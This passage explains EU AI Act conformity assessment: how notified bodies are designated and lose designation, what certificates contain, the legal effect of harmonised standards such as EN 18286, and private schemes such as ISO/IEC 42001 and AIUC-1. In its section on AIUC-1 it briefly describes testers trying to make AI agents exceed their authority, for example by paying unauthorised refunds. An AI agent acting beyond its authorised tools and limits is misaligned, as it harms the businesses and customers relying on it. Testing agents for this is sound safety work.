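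ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012 and covers products of every kind, so accreditation under it cannot by itself show that a body understands training data or machine learning. Accreditation bodies can add requirements for particular sectors, and they will need to do so for AI because Article 31 requires notified bodies to have that expertise.

### Which AI systems a designation covers

The 2026 amendment introduced three groups of designation codes, listed in Annex XIV. AIP codes refer to AI covered by a product law, and AIB codes refer to the three kinds of biometric system. AIH codes describe the technology, such as software that processes text, images or sound, and authorities can combine them with an AIP or AIB code.

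To assess software that detects strokes in brain scans, a body would apply for AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (machine-learning systems that process images and video). A body that knew medical devices well but had only worked with text would therefore have to show that it could assess software that processes scans. If the software also used a language model to draft the radiologist's report, the body would probably need AIH 0301 too, which covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models.

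The list is less clear about AI agents. AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI, but only where no other code applies. Most agents run on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers. Until authorities clarify which code applies to agents, an applicant that wants to assess them would be wise to ask for both.

A notified body that wants to add a code must repeat the application and notification procedure for it. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as technology changes.

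### What the certificate contains

Once designated, a body that follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* decides whether to approve a provider's quality management system and whether to issue a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" for the AI system.

The certificate must name the provider, identify the AI system, and state the examination's conclusions and any conditions on the certificate's validity. The certificate and its annexes must also contain enough information for others to evaluate whether the system conforms. Buyers should read the conditions carefully, because a certificate for stadium software might apply only to certain cameras or a certain version.

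Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, the certificate must be in a language that authorities in the notified body's own country easily understand. A Spanish stadium that uses a Finnish notified body could receive its certificate in Finnish. The certificate states how long it is valid, up to a limit of four or five years, and any supplement expires with it.

A notified body that restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate because the system no longer meets the requirements must act in proportion to the problem, give reasons and inform its notifying authority. Article 44 guarantees providers an appeal against such decisions but does not specify who hears it, so a provider would do well to check the body's appeal procedure before signing a contract.

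### How a body can lose its designation

The Act sets no expiry date for a designation, so the notifying authority relies on monitoring to check that a body still qualifies. Notified bodies must tell the authority about the certificates they issue, refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw, and give it relevant documents on request, including the provider's. If the authority has good reason to think that a body no longer meets Article 31 or is neglecting its duties, it must investigate and let the body respond. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

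The Commission can also investigate a notified body. If it finds the body unfit, it asks the member state to act, and if the member state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. This offers some protection against a member state that is lenient with its own assessors.

A notified body that loses all or part of its designation must inform its clients within 10 days. The notifying authority must identify the certificates the body should never have issued and make the body suspend or withdraw them, so clients may be left without a valid certificate even if they did nothing wrong. The authority must also report its findings to the Commission and the other member states within three months.

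After a notified body is suspended or restricted, its properly issued certificates remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets out a timetable for fixing the problem. They can also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no new certificates of the affected kind in the meantime. If the body cannot look after its existing certificates during that time, the provider has three months to confirm that another qualified body has taken over.

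If a notified body's designation is withdrawn, its properly issued certificates remain valid for nine months, but only if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility in writing. The new body has 12 months to complete its assessment, so the authority may have to extend the certificate. It can extend it by three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months.

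A body that plans to close down must warn its clients at least a year ahead. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes, but only if another body takes them on. These arrangements work better if there are plenty of notified bodies. If only one body were designated for remote biometric identification and it lost its designation, even clients with good software would have no other body to take over their certificates.

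### Bodies that already assess other products

Most of the organisations with relevant experience already assess medical devices, lifts, toys or other products covered by Annex I. The 2026 amendment shortens the process for them by letting a body apply once and be assessed once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for this. A body notified under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and its designation then covers AI in all those kinds of product.

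These bodies may also start assessing AI before they are designated under the Act, but only if the authorities, when notifying them under the product law, checked that they meet the AI Act's rules on independence, outside activities, integrity and competence, and in-house expertise. The expertise rule could be a problem for some bodies because it includes experience with the relevant types of AI, which an authority approving a lift inspector in 2018 had little reason to check.

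Bodies that use this transitional rule must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether they can still assess AI after that date. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power to assess AI. In the recitals, however, that power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

If the power ends in January 2028, there will be a gap of about six months before the AI requirements start to apply to Annex I products on 2 August 2028. A manufacturer could have its product assessed early, but one that waited until spring 2028 would need a body with full designation. If the power continues, a body that applied on time could keep working while the authority considered its application. Recitals cannot override the articles of an EU law, which favours the reading that the power continues, but the article does not clearly settle the question. A manufacturer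 would be safer with a body that expects its designation well before the deadline.

### How many bodies are ready?

The exact number of bodies designated under the AI Act in December 2026 is uncertain, but evidence from the preceding months suggests it was zero or close to zero. NANDO has the current number, which can change with each notification.

A country cannot notify organisations until it has an authority to do so. Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU* found most of them behind schedule a week before that deadline. Many had not announced a choice or had not yet put one into law. When the European Commission proposed the amendment later in 2025, it also reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies.

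Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected the delays to continue. In a statement on the amendment, it argued that designation procedures could begin only after further EU and national legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical devices that contain high-risk AI. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and differences between countries, and feared that the Act would fail for medical devices. It also said the late arrival of harmonised standards would make each assessment more complex.

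This is the view of the assessors, who have an interest in easier designation and later deadlines. They are also well placed to know how long designation takes, and Team-NB based its warning on experience with earlier product laws. Its claim that procedures cannot yet begin is more debatable, because the Act's rules on notification already apply and the European Parliament and Council state that bodies can apply at any time. Still, applying is of little use in a country whose authority is not ready to process applications. The transitional rule should ease the shortage for medical devices, at least until January 2028.

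Providers of biometric systems are worse off, because the transitional rule does not cover biometric systems as such and the requirements apply to them from 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than to medical devices. If designation begins only in early 2027, new bodies will have less than a year to qualify and assess every new system whose provider cannot rely on harmonised standards or common specifications. A company that cannot get an assessment in time will have to delay its launch, while competitors can keep selling models that were on sale before the deadline without having them assessed.

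## What does following a harmonised standard prove?

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The first AI standard cited there was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026, and it was probably still the only one in early December. No cited standard yet covers how accurate, robust or secure an AI system has to be.

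### From request to citation

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission that lists the legal requirements to cover. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission sent its request for the Act's standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It replaced the request in 2025. The Commission's published answers on AI standards list ten requested areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

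CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as observers, and in early 2026 there were seven, mostly from the AI Office. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that these observers advise on the law but do not vote or write any of the text. The officials can still influence the result. In February 2025, about a dozen of them reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

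When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body. The enquiry for the quality management standard began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text in June 2026 and published it in July.

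The Commission then decides whether the standard does what the law requires. It uses a checklist to assess whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests and get an objective answer. Under the checklist, the requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard fits this criterion awkwardly because it is about the company, but the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

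If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the date the standard began to apply. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

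The standard therefore gave no presumption of conformity for the roughly three months between its publication and its citation. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), the British standards body's announcement of 23 July, already described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity". A company that bought it that week got useful guidance, but no legal advantage until October. Anyone checking a supplier's claim should look for the standard in the Official Journal and check the edition and any restrictions, since the Commission can cite only part of a standard.

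### What the presumption gives a provider

Suppose the European Commission one day cites a standard on accuracy, and the provider of the stadium software follows it in full. Under Article 40(1), the law would then presume that the software meets the Act's accuracy requirement. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority that doubted the software would need evidence, such as its own tests showing that the software flags far more innocent spectators than the provider reported. Without a standard, the provider would have to explain why its error rate was acceptable.

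Following a cited harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity that is rebuttable and limited to the requirements the standard covers. A provider that follows a standard on logging gets no presumption on human oversight, and one that follows half of a standard gets the presumption for that half at most. The European Commission therefore overstated the effect when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law.

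While the presumption stands, an authority can also order the removal of a risk from a system that meets every requirement, as with the emergency-call software whose callers had a new illness. Article 79 lets the authority give a fault in the standard as its reason for restricting a system. If the Commission agrees, it must review the standard's citation. Member states and the European Parliament can start the same review by lodging a formal objection. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation, so a provider could lose the presumption despite following the standard in full.

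Following a harmonised standard does not necessarily protect a supplier in a private dispute. In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14), an Irish builder sued its supplier of crushed stone after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the harmonised standard for such stone formed part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. But it also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was of merchantable quality. By the same reasoning, a stadium that sued over useless face-recognition software would probably not lose merely because the supplier had followed a standard.

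### Using another method

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to explain more about how it meets the requirements. Under Annex IV, its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted for each requirement and list any other standards or specifications it used. Under Article 17, its quality management system must also set out how it will ensure compliance if it does not fully apply the harmonised standards or if they do not cover every requirement.

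If the stadium provider measured accuracy with its own laboratory's method, for instance, it would need to show that its test crowds resembled real ones in age, skin colour and lighting. It would also have to state how many false matches it accepts and why, and keep test reports that an authority could check.

This method might well be better than the one in the standard, especially for technology that the standard's drafters never saw, but the provider cannot expect an authority to assume from the outset that it works. Biometric systems also need a notified body if the provider has not applied standards in full.

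### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is for organisations of any size that provide AI systems. It sets requirements for the procedures that providers of high-risk systems must have under Article 17, and gives guidance on implementing them. Article 17 has 13 elements, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and communication with authorities.

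If the stadium software's provider follows the standard, it should have a procedure for deciding when a new version needs new tests. It should also have named people responsible for investigating complaints from wrongly ejected supporters, and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Following EN 18286 may not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17, although the announcements suggest it does. Article 40(1) applies the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) and to certain duties for general-purpose models. Article 17 is in Section 3. Article 40(1) also refers to AI systems that conform to standards, whereas organisations conform to EN 18286. Read literally, it gives no presumption for quality management. The European Commission also tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 in its request to CEN and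 CENELEC.

The Commission's conduct suggests a more generous reading. It requested a quality management standard, reviewed it and cited it, which would have had little point if citation had no effect. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it also treated Article 17 as one of the duties for which a standard could give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* is more cautious and promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with Article 17.

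The literal reading is legally stronger, because the Commission cannot extend Article 40 by citing a standard. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Commission has indicated by citing EN 18286 that it considers the standard adequate for the duty it was written for. A national authority would need a good reason to tell a provider that procedures following the standard fall short of Article 17. But a provider should keep evidence that its procedures meet each element of the article, and not assume that an authority has to prove they don't.

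Some clauses of EN 18286 might also help with Section 2, because Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, which is in that section. Each cited AI standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. If that annex linked a clause only to Article 17, the clause would give no presumption of conformity with Article 9, even if it dealt with risk. Smith describes the draft as designed specifically to address Article 17, so providers have little reason to expect much from it elsewhere.

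### The requirements without a standard

EN 18286 leaves the main product requirements without a cited standard of their own. For the stadium software, its provider would have to settle questions such as these:

| Requirement | Article | What the provider must settle for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which harms to spectators it should foresee, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
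| Data governance | 10 | Which faces, camera angles and weather its data must represent |
| Record-keeping | 12 | What the logs should contain beyond the minimum in the Act |
| Information for users | 13 | How to explain error rates to stadium staff |
| Human oversight | 14 | How the two people who must confirm each match should go about it |
| Accuracy | 15 | How to measure false matches, and how many are too many |
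| Robustness | 15 | How well the software should cope with glare, rain or a failing camera |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which attacks it should withstand, such as tampering with its training data |

The Commission has requested standards for all of these. It did not request one specifically for technical documentation (Article 11), but Annex IV already lists what that documentation must contain.

In February 2026 the European Commission said it was concerned about the delays and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the difficulties inside JTC 21. After publishing EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC described it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

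EN 18286 was cited almost a year after its public enquiry began. At that pace, a standard that entered its enquiry in January 2027 would be cited around the end of the year, just after the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. A standard on accuracy could well take longer, because it has to suit software as different as face recognition and exam grading. Some providers will therefore have to finish their assessments before they can read the relevant standards, and a few may have to redo work once the standards appear.

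### Common specifications and cybersecurity certificates

The Commission could fill the gap itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41, which give the same presumption as a cited standard. It may do so only if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline, did not follow the terms of the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected to be cited within a reasonable time. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding common specifications.

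Providers have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas one that departs from a standard needs only to show that it meets the Act.

In February 2026 the European Commission was not planning to adopt any common specifications. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it could issue guidance in the meantime. Guidance would set out for providers how the Commission reads the Act but would not shift the burden of proof.

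Article 42 adds two narrower presumptions. Under one of them, if a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting in which people will use it, the law presumes that the system meets Article 10(4), the Act's rule on fitting data to that setting. The stadium provider could rely on this if its data came from similar crowds, cameras and weather, but it would still have to satisfy the rest of Article 10, including the rules on bias.

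The other presumption, on cybersecurity, applies to systems with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal, as far as that document covers the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. Similarly, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, a high-risk AI system is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. Neither rule covers accuracy.

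### ISO/IEC 42001 and codes of practice

Companies often advertise that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Following it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The European Commission considered whether it could serve for Article 17 and ruled it out, because the standard and the Act have different objectives and use "risk" in different senses.

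ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include missing a sales target. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Under the ISO definition, a company might reasonably decide that a few wrongful ejections pose little risk to its business, but the Act requires it to consider the harm to the people ejected.

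The older standards also have practical gaps. In slides for a July webinar, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. It found that neither standard covers a compliance strategy with conformity assessment, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does have data management controls, but an organisation can choose which to apply. BSI sells EN 18286, so it has some interest in showing that the older standards are not enough, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's.

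A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to reuse many of its records and routines under EN 18286. BSI presents the new standard as an addition to the old one, not a replacement.

Codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose models, give no presumption of conformity either. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is fair as a contrast with codes, but common specifications and the rules in Article 42 also create presumptions.

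### Should private bodies write the details?

The Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, so a private committee can influence how many innocent people a lawful system may flag. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises the drafting of standards. It argued that harmonised standards had been part of EU law since *James Elliott*, and that drafting them should be as open as lawmaking is expected to be.

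The group objected that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot find out who its experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

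The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. A ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the providers of AI systems. This is a serious difficulty because the people who know, for example, how face recognition fails in the rain often work for companies that sell it.

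But expertise justifies some parts of a standard better than others. An engineer can say how to measure false matches and what it would take to halve them. Whether one wrongful ejection per match day is tolerable is partly a question about how to treat people, on which engineers have no special authority. The Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Drafters therefore have a good deal of freedom where the law requires only that something be "appropriate".

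Nobody has settled how much influence industry has in JTC 21. The Commission has no official statistics on the committee's membership, but it pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This does not answer the complaint, because "independents" may include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who their clients were. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting.

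Groups outside industry have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning. The EU helps fund such participation. Its operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, though these cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission concedes that long procedures, cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold these organisations back.

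CEN and CENELEC made the problem harder in October 2025, when they decided to accelerate the AI standards. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual second vote. EN 18286 seems to have had a second vote anyway, since *Artificial intelligence*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the final text, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. For other standards, skipping the second vote could save months that providers badly need, but it would also remove a chance for national bodies to reject a text that had changed since the public saw it.

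### Who may read the standards and the drafts?

The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the finished standard, EN 18286, from €149.80 in its German edition. That is a small expense for a provider, but a supporter challenging an ejection might need several standards to find out what the software should have done.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because they formed part of EU law and citizens must be able to know the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

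The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so people should have been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026. People who receive a copy do not necessarily have the right to republish it.

The Commission argued that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that it would have to refuse access to them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department did not receive the minutes or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it also told the Ombudsman that five AI Office staff could log in to JTC 21's folders. The Commission may be right that being able to open a file is not the same as holding it, but that will not reassure someone who wants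 to know what the committee discussed.

In September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint, sent the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho 2025). In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. She called these issues significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

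European Ombudsman Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 largely cleared the Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her office's summary of the decision, reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several non-binding suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The decision concerns the Commission's supervision, not the quality of any standard.

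By October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and reported that it contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and measures on access to standards. Parliament and Council still have to agree on the regulation, so JTC 21 may finish much of its work for the AI Act under the present rules.

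## What legal weight does a private certificate or label carry?

A private certificate is an attestation under a voluntary scheme, and the AI Act does not stop a company or university from issuing one. It cannot replace a conformity assessment that the Act requires, however good the testing behind it. It does not entitle a provider to affix the CE marking, and it creates no presumption of conformity. Its legal effects come mostly from contracts, for example when a hospital agrees to buy software only if the supplier keeps it certified.

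This remains true when the certificate concerns a harmonised standard. Suppose an auditing firm certifies that the provider of the stadium software follows EN 18286, the quality management standard. Any legal presumption would come from following the standard, and the certificate would only be evidence that the provider does so. If a market surveillance authority found that nobody had investigated complaints from wrongly ejected supporters, the certificate would be of little help to the provider.

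### How private schemes differ

To understand a private certificate, a buyer needs to know who set the criteria, who did the assessment and whether an accreditation body has checked the assessor's competence for that scheme. The buyer also needs to know whether the certificate covers an organisation, a product, a process or a person, because these are easy to confuse. For example, if a company's compliance officer passes an exam in AI ethics, the resulting certificate covers the officer, not the company's product.

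Accreditation is also easy to misread, because it applies only to a defined activity. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits under AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents. It lists accreditation by three national bodies as one reason to choose BSI, but that accreditation is for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. The accreditation is a sign that BSI is a competent auditor, but it does not make the AIUC-1 audit accredited.

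The table below compares four schemes: ISO/IEC 42001; AIUC-1, from a US start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC); CertifAIEd, run by the engineers' association IEEE; and Trusted AI, which the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) and other partners.

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | Who assesses | Accreditation for the scheme | What the certificate covers |
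|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standards organisations ISO and IEC | A certification body that the company hires | Available from national accreditation bodies | An organisation's AI management system |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE | Assessors whom IEEE authorises | IEEE names no outside accreditation | A product, with separate certificates for people |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with a consortium | Outside auditors, and AIUC for the technical tests | AIUC accredits the auditors itself | A particular AI agent system |
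| Trusted AI | TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners | TÜV AUSTRIA | TÜV AUSTRIA names none | An AI application, for defined uses |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what it leaves out

ISO and IEC write ISO/IEC 42001 but do not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits how the company manages its AI. IEC (2025) classifies this audit as third-party conformity assessment, but the certification body acts under a contract and a voluntary standard, without a designation from a member state.

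Since July 2025 these auditors have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the auditors' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. According to ISO (2025), accreditation bodies can also use the standard to assess certifiers. Unaccredited firms can sell certificates too, so a buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check whether the issuer is accredited for this standard.

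An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that a sole trader can obtain one for the system they run, but not as proof of their personal knowledge of AI.

For the same reason, the certificate is little evidence of whether a given AI model is safe. Suppose a certified developer releases a new language model. The auditor has checked that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The standard does not limit how often a model may give dangerous instructions, and the auditor does not have to measure how often it does. The certificate would still be accurate if the developer faithfully followed its procedure, found that the model gives such instructions fairly often, judged the risk acceptable and released it.

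A certificate's timing and scope further limit what a buyer can infer from it. Management system certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and a developer may release several models in that time without a new certificate. The certificate may cover only some of the company's departments or services, so a buyer should check whether the scope statement includes the team that built the model.

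Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) similarly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering governance across the organisation and AIUC-1 as assessing a specific deployment. Schellman audits under both schemes, so it has a commercial reason to recommend both, but the distinction follows from what each scheme examines.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives some evidence that the company keeps records and has people responsible for fixing faults, which matters when something goes wrong. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, calls the AI Act "the rulebook" and the standard "the operating system" that makes compliance repeatable. That fairly describes how a company might use the two together, but the certificate does not prove that the company complied with the Act.

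An international standard could gain legal effect under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards can adopt international ones in full, and the European version could then be cited in the Official Journal. The Commission did not take this route with ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management.

### IEEE CertifAIEd: certificates for products and people

IEEE uses the name CertifAIEd for several credentials. A professional certificate attests that the holder can apply IEEE's framework for AI ethics, and is open to people with at least a year's experience of using AI at work. IEEE also sets criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a product certificate attests that a system meets the ones relevant to it.

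For a product, the company and IEEE's experts first agree on the scope of the assessment. The experts identify the system's ethical risks and the criteria that apply, then assess the system against those criteria. If the product passes, IEEE issues a mark. The stadium software's provider would presumably have to answer detailed questions about bias and privacy, since the software scans the faces of people who have done nothing wrong. But IEEE describes the scheme as an assessment of ethics governance during design and implementation, so the mark does not necessarily mean anyone measured how often the software picks out the wrong person.

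IEEE also offers a weaker label with a very similar name, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". Individuals who pass two courses and buy a licence, at $999 a year for new assessors, can review a product themselves and use this logo. The company pays $499 a year to list the product in a registry. IEEE calls this a basic review and states that it does not meet the requirements for product certification. Upgrading to the full certificate costs a one-time fee of $2,999, minus what the company paid for the listing. A buyer who notices only the word "CertifAIEd" could easily mistake the basic review for the full assessment.

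IEEE also advertises the product programme as demonstrating "compliance with regulatory mandates". In the EU, a private certificate cannot demonstrate this, although the assessment may help a provider prepare for the AI Act.

### AIUC-1: an agent certificate linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is narrower than the other schemes because it applies only to AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas, from data and security to effects on society. Several require outside testing at least every three months for problems such as invented answers, harmful outputs and actions the agent should not take.

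AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates how this might work for an agent that could pay an unauthorised refund. The company would provide evidence that the agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that it records each use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. This would provide much more information about the agent's behaviour than an audit of the company's policies.

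Outside auditors check the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, estimates the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Before the tests, AIUC's team looks for gaps and helps the company close them. That probably makes agents safer, but it also means AIUC advises on a system it will later test and certify. The AI Act's independence rules would bar a notified body from doing this.

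In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser describes a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

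AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if insured agents caused losses. This argument is serious but applies only to agents that AIUC insures. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the certificate and the insurance as separate products, and a company may buy the certificate without the insurance. If a certified but uninsured agent caused harm, AIUC might lose some of its reputation but would have no claim to pay.

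AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a certificate held by a provider does not show that a bank has configured the product properly. An agent that passed its tests with read-only access to accounts might behave differently once a bank allowed it to make payments. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment when a change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions could affect the risk.

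Buyers should also check how the company met each requirement. AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse, which includes help with chemical or biological weapons, is to "implement or document guardrails", so a company may be able to meet it with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to examine the testing behind the safety and society requirements especially carefully. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results and checking which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

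### TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme with a university

TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI comes closer than the other schemes to certifying that a product is safe. *Solution*, the company's description of the scheme, says the certificate confirms "the robustness, safety and suitability" of an application for defined uses. TÜV AUSTRIA checks documents, interviews staff and inspects the machine-learning components, including their protection against manipulation. After certification, it carries out a monitoring audit each year and requires re-certification after three years.

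Its catalogue has 21 test categories for security, 14 for data protection, nine for ethics and 12 for the AI itself, which include data, choice of model and error handling. According to TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), the method also includes risk-based minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent data. For the stadium software, an assessor might collect new photographs of crowds, count the false matches and compare the result with a minimum requirement set in advance.

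The scheme currently covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Face recognition would probably qualify, but most current chatbots probably wouldn't because their training relies heavily on other methods.

The university, JKU, mainly contributes research. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), who set out the framework in a white paper, work for TÜV AUSTRIA, JKU, a software research centre in Hagenberg and a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. JKU's *Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen* lists the work as funded research with TÜV AUSTRIA's holding company and the Hagenberg centre. TÜV AUSTRIA sells and issues the certificates, so researchers can contribute statistical methods that a testing company might lack without deciding whether a particular customer passes.

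The university's name adds scientific credibility but no legal authority. Even if TÜV AUSTRIA became a notified body for biometric systems, it would have to carry out the Act's own procedure and issue a separate certificate, though it might reuse some of the test results.

### Voluntary certificates that EU law recognises

EU law provides for some voluntary certificates, including those under Articles 42 and 43 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A data protection authority, or the European board on which the authorities sit, must approve the criteria for these certificates. Only an authority or an accredited certification body may issue one, and it lasts at most three years. In October 2022 the board approved the first set of criteria valid across the EU, for a scheme called Europrivacy.

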